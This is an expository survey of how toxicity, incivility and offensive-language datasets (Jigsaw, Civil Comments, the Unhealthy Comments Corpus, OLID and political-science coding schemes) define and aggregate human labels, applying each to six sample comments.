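In 2018 Jigsaw used the Wikipedia toxicity data for its first competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes a copy with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. Each comment has labels for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. A label is 1 if the majority of raters assigned it and 0 otherwise.

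Binary labels remove the distinctions in the upper part of the toxicity scale. A gloomy comment that most raters placed under "neither" gets the same 0 as a thoughtful and helpful one. This protects the gloomy comment, because it enters the training data as ordinary non-toxic text. But the dataset has no label for anger, criticism or disagreement, so enough comments expressing them must be labeled 0 for a classifier to learn that they are acceptable.

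The majority rule also hides how close a vote was. Wulczyn and colleagues had already trained personal-attack classifiers on either the majority's verdict or the fraction of raters who saw an attack. Those trained on the fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict. For the best type of classifier, the chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless comment rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that split votes partly reflect the comment itself and aren't only noise.

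Jigsaw accepted this criticism in the overview of its fourth Kaggle competition, which returned to the Wikipedia comments. It conceded that a majority vote "discards meaningful information" and proposed showing raters two comments and asking which is more toxic, so that they don't have to agree on a threshold. However, Jigsaw warned that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic. Raters would therefore rank two pieces of civil criticism largely by chance, and the ranking wouldn't show that both were harmless.

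### Civil Comments and the fraction of raters

Jigsaw's second competition used about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in for news sites that closed in 2017. According to TensorFlow, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used the four-level scale from Perspective API's published guidelines, with "hard to say" instead of "not sure". They counted 8% of the comments as toxic.

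In the Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset, a comment's toxicity value is the fraction of raters who called it toxic or very toxic. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, the competition counted a comment as toxic if this value was 0.5 or more, so an even split among raters was enough. Even splits can easily occur because most comments had few raters. Of the comments studied in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 66% had exactly four.

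The table applies this rule to invented votes from four raters. For comparison, it also applies the strict majority rule of the 2018 dataset and the averaging rule from the previous section, whose values run from −2 for "very toxic" to 1 for "not toxic".

| Votes | Fraction toxic | At least half | Strict majority | Average below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 toxic, 2 not toxic | 0.5 | toxic | not toxic | not toxic (0) |
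| 1 very toxic, 1 toxic, 1 hard to say, 1 not toxic | 0.5 | toxic | not toxic | toxic (−0.5) |
| 1 very toxic, 3 hard to say | 0.25 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic (−0.5) |

All three rules are reasonable ways to combine votes, but they give different results on every row. When raters are split on a harsh but harmless comment, the choice of rule can matter as much as the definition of toxicity. The fraction also counts "hard to say" votes as "not toxic", which lowers the toxicity scores of comments that leave raters unsure.

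In *civil comments*, Hugging Face's copy of the data, the comment "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" has a toxicity score of 0.893617 and an insult score of 0.87234. These decimals fit 42 and 41 votes out of 47, so nearly all the annotators called it toxic and nearly all saw an insult. A comment made up of laughter and "suck it" scores 0.46 for toxicity and falls just short of the toxic label. Another comment accuses ranchers of acting mostly out of greed and says that nobody should be allowed to let animals destroy public land. It scores 0 on every attribute, including insult.

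Under the later rating form in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, this criticism of a group's motives could count as an insult simply because it is negative. The raters evidently had a narrower idea of an insult. One example can't show how often they applied it, but it shows that a severe remark about people's motives could pass with no votes against it.

### "Sad" and "disagree" are reactions

The original Civil Comments records have fields called "sad" and "disagree", which record users' reactions rather than raters' labels. Hugging Face lists both as metadata about the source of a comment, along with "funny", "wow" and the number of likes. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a searchable version of the data, describes "sad" as the number of reactions from users. The toxicity value comes from paid raters, so clicking "disagree" doesn't raise that value.

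A "sad" reaction does not mean that the comment's author was sad. Readers might leave many "sad" reactions on a cheerful report of a factory closure, while a despairing comment might get none because few people read it. The counts also depend on how many readers saw a comment, whereas the toxicity value is a proportion.

A researcher could still use the two kinds of data together by taking the comments with many "disagree" reactions and checking how often raters called them toxic. This would show whether unpopular opinions get worse ratings. The standard version of the data from TensorFlow leaves out the reaction counts, so this check requires the raw files.

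### Ratings without the conversation

The Civil Comments raters saw replies without the comments they answered, so an angry answer to a racist remark looked the same to them as unprovoked anger. Jigsaw and its partners later had raters label about 10,000 comments with the previous comment visible. *Research* reports that context can make a post seem either more or less toxic, and that a significant number of ratings change without it.

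Showing raters the previous comment doesn't necessarily make them more lenient toward replies to toxic comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that when raters saw each reply alone, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be rated toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. When they saw both comments, the ratio was 3.36. Seeing an insult may lead raters to read the reply as part of a fight, but the previous comment can also reveal hostility that isn't apparent from the reply alone.

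Labels also depend on the rater, even when the definitions are the same. *"You" Is Not Toxic* gave the Civil Comments question to Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Haiku called 22% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% by the crowd's labels. Much of the difference came from comments that address somebody. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

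Jigsaw also tried to catch harm that raters might miss. For about 50,000 of the comments, raters labelled the text explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive, not offensive or "not sure". They also marked covert forms of offense, such as sarcasm and microaggressions (small slights against members of a group). These labels are better suited to finding politely worded discrimination than a search for rude language is. According to TensorFlow's documentation, however, the data may have a quality problem.

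### A questionnaire with exclusions

The Unhealthy Comments Corpus differs most from the other datasets. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) wanted to include comments that share an opinion but are likely to antagonise, hurt or deter other people. They took 44,355 comments of up to 250 characters from the website of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and had 588 raters complete a questionnaire about them.

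Raters first decide whether a comment "has a place in a healthy online conversation". The instructions describe such a conversation as one in which people post in good faith, aren't overly hostile or destructive, and generally invite others to take part. It may include "robust engagement and debate". Comments don't have to be friendly, grammatical, well constructed, intellectual or free of vulgarity. Raters should also do their best to ignore their own opinion of the claim in the comment.

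The remaining questions cover six attributes, and several of them contain exclusions of their own.

| Attribute | Wording that limits it | Share of comments | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | must be intended to insult, antagonise, provoke or troll "other users" | 4.7% | 0.39 |
| Condescending | implies that other commenters are ignorant, childlike, naive or unintelligent | 5.5% | 0.36 |
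| Hostile | must be "needlessly" hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 |
| Unfair generalisation | a member of the group would find it unfair | 2.0% | 0.35 (for any generalisation) |
| Sarcastic | not all humour or nastiness is sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 |
| Dismissive | rejects or ridicules a comment "without good reason", or pushes someone out; disagreement alone is not enough | 3.1% | 0.31 |
| Unhealthy overall | need not be friendly or free of vulgarity to be healthy | 7.5% | 0.26 |

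The words "needlessly" and "without good reason" make justification part of the definition, which the questions about attacks and toxicity do not. Hostility towards someone who has earned it, or a blunt rejection of a bad argument, therefore need not count. This wording is clearly better at allowing for harsh but fair judgement than a form that covers only rudeness and its effect.

But the raters' working conditions made these words hard to apply. They saw neither the article nor the previous comments, so they often couldn't know what a commenter was rejecting or why. They also had to set aside their own view of the claim, which made it hard to judge whether a commenter had good reason to reject it. And they took an average of only 12 to 13 seconds to answer the whole questionnaire for each comment.

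The examples in *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021) suggest that the categories also contain open attacks. The example of a dismissive comment is "You are certifiably a nut job with that comment", which would surely count as a personal attack if posted on Wikipedia. In a subtler example, labelled sarcastic, the commenter advises a user to write again because a few right-wing buzzwords are still unused.

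### What the pilot raters got wrong

Price and colleagues tested their questions in small trials before the main annotation job. Some raters called all humour sarcastic, and some treated polite disagreement as dismissive. The second mistake shows that raters can judge a negative response harmful even when its tone is civil.

The researchers got the best results by relying mainly on what raters already understood by a word and adding a brief explanation where trials had revealed confusion. One such explanation is that disagreement isn't necessarily dismissive. The researchers also tried fuller and more precise definitions, but these did not reliably improve agreement or label quality. Plain questions such as "Is this comment dismissive?" did not work best for every attribute.

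The researchers also used test comments, for which they had set the correct answers. One comment in seven was a test, and the researchers removed any rater whose accuracy fell below 78% and discarded that rater's earlier labels. They chose some of the tests to catch raters who confused disagreement with dismissiveness. The raters who labeled the final data therefore learned the distinction from practice as well as from the note, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects. It also gives no figures for the trials, in which the researchers judged quality by looking for answers that seemed wrong to them.

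The researchers wanted raters to understand the question in the same way, so that any disagreement would be about the comment. Wulczyn and colleagues, by contrast, simply looked for the wording with the highest agreement. On the researchers' view, a low alpha can reflect thoughtful disagreement rather than a failure, but it can also reflect raters' mistakes. For example, the raters collectively judged that a comment calling someone an ignorant arsehole was not needlessly hostile, which the researchers consider an obvious error.

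To combine the answers, they weighted each rater by accuracy on the test comments. In their example, four raters with weights of 0.78, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 answer "yes" and one with a weight of 1.0 answers "no". The label is "yes", with a confidence of 3.48/4.48 ≈ 0.78, compared with 0.8 without weights. Because all weights lie between 0.78 and 1, two raters can't outvote the other three, so in groups this small the weights only break ties and adjust the confidence.

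### Unhealthy mostly meant hostile

The overall question left the most to the raters' discretion. Its few test comments were extreme, such as highly abusive ones, so a rater could be strict or lenient about everything else without losing the job. Agreement was correspondingly low. When Price and colleagues used one rater's answer to predict the others' answers, the score for "unhealthy" was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for "hostile".

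Despite this disagreement, comments rated unhealthy tended to be rated hostile or antagonistic too, but the "unhealthy" rating correlated very little with sarcasm, condescension, dismissiveness or unfair generalisation. Raters noticed these attributes but mostly still accepted the comments as part of a healthy conversation. The paper's conclusion describes the attributes as "mostly correlated" with unhealthiness, which is hard to reconcile with its results.

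The correlations don't describe the whole collection, because the researchers calculated them only from comments that had at least one of the six attributes. Raters also answered all the questions on one form, and reading about hostility there may have led them to connect it with unhealthy conversation. But the form presented sarcasm and condescension in the same way, as things that may lead to unhealthy conversations, and raters largely didn't make that connection.

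Raters labelled 8% of comments toxic in Civil Comments and 7.5% unhealthy in the Canadian newspaper data, but these similar shares don't show that they would apply the two labels to the same comments. The comments came from different websites, the Canadian set contains only short ones, and no group of raters answered both questions about the same texts. Perspective API's scores for the Canadian comments are better evidence. According to Price and colleagues, they show that the attributes other than hostility and antagonism capture something distinct from open toxicity.

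### The attack question and the health form on the test comments

The table shows how a careful rater might apply the two forms to the six test comments.

| Comment | Personal attack? | Place in a healthy conversation? | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | no | yes | none, unless the hostility seems needless |
| Sadness | no | probably | none |
| Criticism | no | yes | none |
| Harsh but fair judgement | uncertain | probably | none, if the rater knows the facts |
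| Insult | yes, on the recipient | no | hostile, antagonistic, condescending |
| Polite exclusion | uncertain | uncertain | unfair generalisation |

The angry patient's comment fares better under the unhealthy conversation form than under Perspective API's. It doesn't attack a person, and the form explicitly permits vulgarity. The clinic has also cancelled more than once, which gives the patient a reason to be hostile, so the word "needlessly" favours the answer "no".

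Nothing in the attack question applies to the sad comment. A rater using the health form might object that the comment contributes no ideas, but the form doesn't require comments to be "intellectual or substantive". The sad comment isn't hostile, and many readers would take it as an invitation to reply.

Criticism of the article should not be flagged on either form, as long as raters distinguish the article from its author. The definition of dismissiveness mentions only other comments and commenters, so it doesn't cover rejecting an article. A rater who extends the definition to articles might notice that the comment contains no reasons for rejecting the article, but the note about disagreement should help in that case.

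The judgement on the minister shows the difference between the forms most clearly. It is a negative verdict on an absent person, like "Bob sucks", and the attack question makes no exception for verdicts that are true or that concern public office. The health form counts hostility only if it is needless, and lying to parliament twice is a good reason to call someone unfit. The minister is also unlikely to be one of the "other users" whom an antagonistic comment targets. But raters see only the comment, so one who has never heard of the lies, or doesn't believe the minister lied, can follow the form correctly and still find the comment needlessly hostile.

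The polite exclusion could pass both forms. A rater might not recognise it as an attack because it doesn't name an individual and its tone is calm, although "another kind of attack or harassment" could still cover it. It also treats everyone from a country alike, which a member of that group could reasonably call unfair. But the health form lets raters mark a comment as an unfair generalisation and still judge that it belongs in a healthy conversation, and in practice they seldom linked unfair generalisations with unhealthiness.

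## Incivility in research on political discussion

Researchers who study political discussion usually measure incivility rather than toxicity. They want to know whether rude argument damages democracy, so they must decide whether to treat rudeness and harm as the same thing. Their definitions differ so widely that a polite proposal to take away a group's right to vote is civil under one and a threat to democracy under another.

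### Bad manners and threats to democracy

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) distinguished civility from good manners. She called bad manners "impolite" and kept "uncivil" for disrespect towards "the collective traditions of democracy". In her example, a driver who cuts someone off on the highway is rude but does no lasting damage to the common good. She argued that etiquette makes conversation reserved and tepid, whereas democracy can benefit from heated disagreement.

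Her coders (trained raters) marked a message as uncivil if the writer did any of three things: threatened democracy, for example by proposing to overthrow a democratic government by force; stereotyped people; or threatened other people's rights, such as the freedom to speak.

A separate list for impoliteness included name-calling ("weirdo", "traitor"), aspersions ("reckless", "irrational"), synonyms for "liar", hyperbole ("outrageous"), vulgarity, sarcasm and writing in capitals. Many of these are common ways to express a negative opinion. Someone who calls a budget reckless is impolite by this list, but the label does not imply harm.

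Papacharissi applied both lists to 268 messages from 20 threads in political newsgroups, an early form of internet discussion board. The two coders agreed closely, with scores of 0.91 for incivility and 0.89 for impoliteness on an index from 0 to 1 that allows for chance. They found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14%). Since 80 messages were impolite, uncivil or both, 17 were both, and the other 21 uncivil messages contained nothing impolite.

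These figures support the distinction, but the incivility counted is often milder than the definition suggests. Only six of the uncivil messages threatened democracy and 11 threatened someone's rights, while 27 used stereotypes antagonistically. The coding instructions give "liberal" as an example of a mild stereotype, alongside a homophobic slur. Coders could therefore put a writer who sneered at an opponent as a liberal in the same category as one who wanted to overthrow the government.

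### Five forms of a disrespectful tone

In a 2014 study of comments on newspaper websites, Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains went back to defining incivility by tone. Their definition, quoted in Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* (2022), covers anything that conveys an "unnecessary disrespectful tone" towards a forum, its participants or the "topics" they discuss. They coded five forms: name-calling, aspersion, accusations of lying, vulgarity, and pejorative terms for the way someone speaks. According to Rossini, they found incivility more often under hard news and sports stories than under stories about health, entertainment or lifestyle.

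The word "topics" makes this definition broad. A comment can be uncivil because it is disrespectful about a tax or a football match, even if it attacks nobody. The word "unnecessary" narrows the definition by implying that some disrespect is necessary. But coders can identify all five forms without judging whether the disrespect was necessary. For example, they can record an accusation of lying without asking whether anyone lied.

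### What the public calls uncivil

Muddiman (2017), in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, asked ordinary Americans which kinds of political behaviour they considered uncivil. She distinguished two levels of incivility. The personal level is impoliteness, including insults, obscene language, and emotional displays such as yelling or extreme anger. The public level covers violations of the norms of democratic decision-making, such as refusal to compromise, misinformation or secret donations.

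She first applied these categories to 279 news texts to find realistic examples. Her example of misinformation is "saying that a person is lying", which puts an accusation of lying in the same category as a false rumour, even if the accusation is true.

In the first experiment, 258 people rated 24 short descriptions of political behaviour from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). The second used 1,024 people and descriptions only about politicians. Muddiman used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, to see whether the ratings reflected the two levels.

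| Type of behaviour | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-level incivility | 3.88 | 3.64 |
| Public-level incivility | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Civil behaviour | 1.68 | 1.95 |

Participants rated both kinds of incivility above the midpoint of 3 and considered rudeness worse than obstruction, the reverse of Papacharissi's priorities. The public evidently doesn't see bad manners as a minor matter, although these experiments compared insults with political deadlock, not with threats to anyone's rights.

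The boundary between the two levels is also less clear than the theory suggests. A model with separate factors for personal and public incivility fitted the second set of answers only slightly better than a model with a single incivility factor. Participants also grouped some items differently from the theory. They put phony campaign advertisements with the insults, and they put politicians who say that their opponents "are wrong on most political issues" with those who refuse to compromise. Saying that opponents are wrong is plain disagreement, but Muddiman reports averages for whole groups of items, so it isn't clear whether participants found it uncivil by itself.

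### Tone and substance

Rossini keeps the tone-based idea of incivility but locates harm in intolerance, which is a matter of substance. She calls a comment uncivil if it contains a feature, such as a vulgar word or name-calling, that one could remove to make the comment civil without changing its substance. An intolerant comment threatens or harasses people, discriminates against them because of who they are or what they believe, or denies them liberties and a part in public life. One of her examples is the statement that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which is intolerant even though it contains no rude word to remove.

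She tested the distinction on comments about 157 political news stories from 2015 that Portal UOL, Brazil's largest online news portal, had shared on its Facebook page. Some comments came from Facebook and others from the news sites where the stories first appeared. Two coders labelled 12,330 comments. They read each story first and labelled its comments in sequence, so they had far more context than Jigsaw's raters. They labelled incivility and intolerance separately, and a comment could have both labels.

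Rossini reports that 37.8% of the comments were uncivil and 7.8% intolerant, and that 52% of the intolerant comments were also uncivil. Per 1,000 comments, this works out as follows:

| | Intolerant | Not intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncivil** | 41 | 337 |
| **Civil** | 37 | 585 |

Using incivility to find intolerance in this collection would miss almost half of the intolerant comments. It would also flag about eight comments that were rude but not intolerant for every intolerant one it caught.

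Uncivil and intolerant comments appeared in different settings. The odds of incivility were about 30% higher when a comment expressed disagreement, but 39% lower when it replied directly to another user. Rossini infers that people often use harsh language to press a point rather than to attack the person they are talking to. Intolerance was more common under stories about minorities, activism, public policy and international affairs, and its odds were 43% higher on Facebook than on the news sites. The news sites' moderators had probably removed some intolerant comments before she collected the data.

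One of her conclusions goes further than her results. In the abstract, she describes intolerance as likely in homogeneous discussions, where nobody objects. She had predicted that intolerance would be less common where people disagreed, but she found no significant relationship between the two.

### The definitions and the six test comments

The table shows each scheme applied to the test comments. Muddiman developed her categories for the behaviour of politicians and media figures, so her column extends them to online comments.

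| Comment | Papacharissi | Coe, Kenski and Rains | Muddiman | Rossini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | impolite | vulgarity | personal-level | uncivil |
| Sadness | neither | none | neither | neither |
| Criticism | probably neither | none, or aspersion | neither | possibly uncivil |
| Harsh but fair judgement | impolite | accusation of lying | public-level | uncivil |
| Insult | impolite | name-calling | personal-level | uncivil |
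| Polite exclusion | uncivil | none | unclear | intolerant |

The angry patient's comment fits a category in every scheme, because "fucking" is vulgar regardless of its target. Under the 2014 definition, a coder could object that the comment shows no disrespect for the forum, its participants or its topic, but vulgarity is one of the five forms, and a coder working from the list will probably tick it. The comment would fit Muddiman's category even without the swear word if "furious" counts as extreme anger.

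None of these definitions count the sad comment as uncivil. Criticism of the article is less likely to be labeled uncivil under them than toxic on Perspective API's form, but Rossini's subtypes of incivility include attacks on arguments or perspectives, which might cover "its main claim is wrong". "Badly researched" is also close in meaning to "reckless", which Papacharissi lists as an aspersion.

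A scheme with a code for accusations of lying would label the judgement on the minister uncivil because of the word "lied", even though we assume that the judgement is true. No scheme has an exception for accusations that the facts support. Rossini's own test for incivility points to a different result. Removing "fucking" from the patient's comment leaves the complaint unchanged, but changing "lied to parliament" to "gave parliament false information" removes the claim that the minister knew the truth. The accusation is part of the substance, so by that test it shouldn't make the comment uncivil. Rossini nevertheless includes lying among her subtypes of incivility, in a combined category with aspersions.

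*More Than Just Shouting?* (Rossini, 2021) distinguishes incivility towards other users from incivility towards political elites. This distinction helps with the minister, who holds power and isn't taking part in the conversation. But the paper still treats the judgement as a kind of incivility and only records whom it targets.

The polite exclusion, by contrast, contains none of the five forms, so a scheme based on tone would not flag it. It would count as uncivil under Papacharissi's question about threats to rights and as intolerant under Rossini's definition, because it would deny a group a say in public life. The comment could be read innocently, since many countries restrict voting to citizens. However, it singles out people from one country, and a coder who had read the news story could better judge what the writer meant.

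### Who decides what is unnecessary

Definitions based on tone often include a word like "unnecessary". Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves, whom Rossini also quotes, wrote in 2005 of "gratuitous asides" that show a lack of respect for the opposition or frustration with it. The questionnaire for the Unhealthy Comments Corpus asked about "needlessly" hostile comments. Definitions with such words are supposed to leave out harshness that serves a purpose, but someone has to judge whether it does.

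In a content analysis, the researcher makes part of the judgement about what is uncivil in advance, by deciding which features to count. A researcher who includes a code for vulgarity, for example, treats swearing as unnecessary by default. The coder makes the rest of the judgement, and people judge their own side more leniently than their opponents. Muddiman gave some participants descriptions of behaviour by politicians from their own party, and gave others descriptions of the same behaviour by the opposing party. In the first experiment, the average incivility rating was 2.90 for people's own party and 3.35 for the other party. The gap in the second experiment was of similar relative size. Participants also rated their own party as less uncivil than politicians whose party they didn't know, so the gap came partly from favouritism towards their own party and not only from hostility to the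 other.

On this evidence, a supporter of the minister and a supporter of the opposition may disagree about whether "unfit for office" is necessary, even if both follow the definition carefully. An average of the ratings would therefore depend on the political make-up of the raters.

In research that Rossini reviews, people found attacks on someone's conduct or character more uncivil than attacks on policy positions. Harsh criticism of a minister is therefore likely to seem less civil than equally harsh criticism of the minister's budget. Participants also found name-calling and vulgarity highly uncivil, but not aspersions.

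Nai's *Incivility Does Not Exist* takes this argument to its extreme. It treats incivility as a perception and argues that people perceive even insults and ridicule differently from one situation to another. That is a good reason not to expect one correct label for every comment. Some labels are still more useful than others, because raters can agree on whether a comment proposes to take away somebody's vote, however rude they find it. Rossini expects intolerance to be less open to interpretation than incivility for this reason, though she didn't test whether ordinary readers agree on it more often.

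### Whether incivility is harmful in itself

Some evidence of harm concerns people who leave or stay silent. Papacharissi cites research on an Indian political newsgroup where angry and offensive messages often deterred or intimidated participants. Rossini reports that incivility can discourage people who avoid conflict. She also cites studies in which it may have influenced polarisation, lowered trust, damaged the credibility of news media or provoked more incivility from readers on the same side.

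Political conflict in the news has similar effects. In an experiment in *The Instability of Incivility*, a dissertation on American politics, participants felt more anxiety and aversion after seeing conflict in the news, particularly when it combined the dissertation's interpersonal and public forms of conflict. Muddiman, Warner and Schumacher-Rutherford (2021) cite lower trust in government and weaker belief in its legitimacy among the effects of political attacks. These findings are about politicians and journalists, so they are only indirect evidence about angry reader comments under articles.

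The evidence for benefits is just as varied. According to Rossini, other studies have found that incivility draws attention to arguments, helps people remember them, increases interest in politics and encourages participation in comment sections. Some people find it entertaining. Both sets of findings can be true of the same thread, but a count of comments would show only the people incivility attracted, not those who decided against commenting.

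In Rossini's data, uncivil comments often contain reasons. The odds of incivility were 61% higher in comments that justified an opinion, whereas intolerant comments were less likely to include a justification. She concludes that incivility is "not empty offensive shouting". Her coders accepted any attempt at an explanation, however poor, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the arguments. Comment length may also explain part of the association, because a long comment has more room for both a reason and an insult. Rossini names the story's topic and the platform as controls in this analysis, but not comment length.

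Critics also object to civility norms on political grounds, independent of such effects. Rossini argues that people in power can use standards of civility to silence others, and she points to accounts that dismissed protests and social movements as uncivil. Papacharissi draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who criticised the ideal of a single, rational public sphere because it had excluded women and people without property. A rule that everyone must speak calmly is harder on people who have something to be angry about, though it may look neutral.

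This objection is convincing against removing comments for their tone alone, but less convincing as a reason to ignore tone. Papacharissi claims that offensive behaviour has no lasting repercussions for democracy unless it targets social groups, but her study counts messages and doesn't measure repercussions. Rossini acknowledges that she didn't test how either kind of comment affects readers. Incivility can also harm the people it is aimed at, and a guideline that recorded only intolerance would miss this. "You are an idiot" isn't intolerant, because it attacks no group and denies nobody's rights, but someone who receives fifty such replies a day has a good reason to stop posting.

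Researchers who label tone and substance separately don't need to settle the dispute before annotation begins. Rega and Marchetti (2023), in *Incivility in Online Discussion*, also favour distinguishing impolite comments from intolerant ones, so that researchers don't treat all incivility as a threat to democracy. One moderator could then act on intolerance and leave most rudeness alone, while another could set stricter rules on both for a support group.

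### Perspective scores and American news

Many researchers wanted to measure incivility without paying coders, and Perspective API was convenient. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the API's toxicity scores matched human ratings. The scores came from an early version of the model, but the study still shows what can go wrong when a measure built for one concept is used for another.

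The researchers took 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from Fox News's *Hannity*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and *PBS NewsHour*. One rater read each transcript and marked passages that were notably civil or uncivil. The researchers prepared 219 excerpts of about 200 words, most of them around the marked passages and some chosen at random. Two other raters scored each excerpt on four ten-point scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. The researchers averaged the four to get an incivility score. Correlations between the scores from each pair of raters ranged from 0.65 to 0.86.

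| Programme | Human rating (1 to 10) | Perspective score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Perspective's scores and the human ratings identified the same programme as the least civil but put the other two in opposite order. Across the excerpts, the scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51. For whole transcripts, the number of passages the rater had marked as uncivil correlated at only 0.29 with the number that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above.

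The human scales don't perfectly separate incivility from negative sentiment either, because a distressed speaker can be agitated without being rude. Averaging the scales limits the problem. A grieving witness rated 9 for agitation and 2 on each of the other three scales would average (9 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3.75, which is still on the civil side.

Sarcasm explains part of the mismatch. Raters gave 7.75 to an MSNBC excerpt that mocked the president as "his majesty" and joked that he doesn't read, but Perspective gave it 0.15. *Hannity* had more of the open name-calling common in online comments, which Perspective detected more easily.

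Vocabulary is the other part of the explanation for the reversed order. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into five short sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page", none of which is rude whatever the word. Yet "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "women", "kill", "murdered", "garbage" and "hypocrisy" each raised the toxicity score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. Excerpts from PBS contained such words far more often than those from MSNBC.

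Another 325 inoffensive words raised the scores without reaching 0.5. They included neutral words such as "child", "church", "president" and "you", and negative ones such as "bad", "worse", "painful", "crying", "fraud", "lie" and "lied". It is hard to describe a misfortune or accuse a politician of dishonesty without the negative ones. Some of the increases were tiny, because a word made the list if its average score was two standard deviations above that of common words, or about 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11. A moderator who looked only at high scores would miss these small errors, but they add up when a researcher averages the scores of a whole programme, especially one that reports on wars and crimes.

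PBS also broadcast strong negative language that wasn't uncivil in context. A teacher from a school where there had been a shooting called the idea of arming teachers the "stupidest thing" she had ever heard, and someone describing life after a disaster said it "sucks right now". The researchers considered these words offensive, but neither speaker was attacking anybody in the conversation. Hede and colleagues advised social scientists not to use Perspective to study incivility in political discourse.

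More recent research examines whether people themselves can tell tone from substance. *Misreading uncivil and intolerant anti-immigration content in digital spheres* (2025) notes that researchers know little about whether users recognise incivility and intolerance. In *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, Rossini and Vaccari (2025) designed an experiment for Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its twelve conditions vary the type of intolerance (discrimination, hateful speech or violent threats), the tone (civil or uncivil) and the target (women or LGBT people). Comparing civil and uncivil versions of the same message can show whether polite wording makes people take intolerance less seriously.

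## Offensive and abusive language in academic datasets

Computer scientists who build collections of harmful comments usually call them "offensive" or "abusive" rather than "uncivil". They take most of their material from Twitter and Reddit, and many of their definitions are only a sentence long. Some schemes apply the label to any comment with a swear word, others require an attack on somebody, and two mention anger or intense emotion. The angry patient's comment about the clinic can therefore be labelled offensive, abusive or harmless, depending on the dataset.

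### Swearing at nobody

*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) presented the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a collection of 14,100 English tweets. Raters first decided whether a tweet was offensive. If it was, they decided whether the offence had a target and, if so, whether that target was an individual, a group or something else.

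The paper defines an offensive tweet as one containing "any form of non-acceptable language (profanity) or a targeted offense", so swearing counts as offensive even when it attacks nobody. One of its examples, "IM FREEEEE!!!! WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE", has the labels "offensive" and "untargeted", although the writer seems to be celebrating the end of an ordeal. In *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a competition that used the same scheme for several languages, a text gets the label "not offensive" only if it is "neither offensive, nor profane".

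The 4,640 offensive tweets in OLID divide as follows:

| Target | Tweets | Share of offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | 2,507 | 54% |
| A group | 1,152 | 25% |
| Something else | 430 | 9% |
| None | 551 | 12% |

The first label alone does not distinguish an exasperated tweet about a bad week from a threat, but anyone who uses all the labels can remove the 551 untargeted tweets and keep the attacks.

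The "something else" category covers organisations, situations, events and issues, so a tweet can count as a targeted insult even if its target is something that cannot feel hurt, such as a tax. In 2019, the two neural networks that Zampieri and colleagues trained did not correctly identify any of the test tweets in this category. The researchers attributed this to the variety of targets and the small number of examples.

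Half of the tweets came from searches for political terms, because such tweets are more often offensive. Raters found 38% of the tweets from the search for "liberals" offensive, and 23% of those from the search for "conservatives". Under the annotation scheme, an individual target can be a famous person, and a group target can be people with the same political affiliation. Harsh judgments of politicians and parties can therefore count as insults, and the paper gives no rule for telling an insult from criticism.

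Two raters labelled each tweet, and they agreed on all three levels about 60% of the time. A third rater decided the rest. In an earlier trial, five experts agreed closely on whether tweets were offensive. Their Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.83, but the researchers calculated it from only 21 tweets.

### A category without a definition

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues wanted to stop researchers from treating all offensive language as hate speech. Their raters chose between hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. The paper defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a particular group or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. It does not separately define "offensive".

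The researchers told raters to consider the context and not to assume that a tweet was hate speech because it contained a particular word, "however offensive". This instruction protects a writer who swears from the most serious label, but it doesn't help raters choose between "offensive" and "neither", where the angry patient's comment belongs. A rater might also infer from the wording that some words are offensive in any context.

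Raters labelled 24,802 tweets, classing 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive by majority vote. These figures don't show how people would label ordinary complaints, because every tweet contained at least one term from Hatebase, an online list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. The most clearly harmless tweets contained words such as "charlie" and "bird", which people seldom use hatefully. The dataset therefore includes many tweets with slurs and few that express anger or sadness without them.

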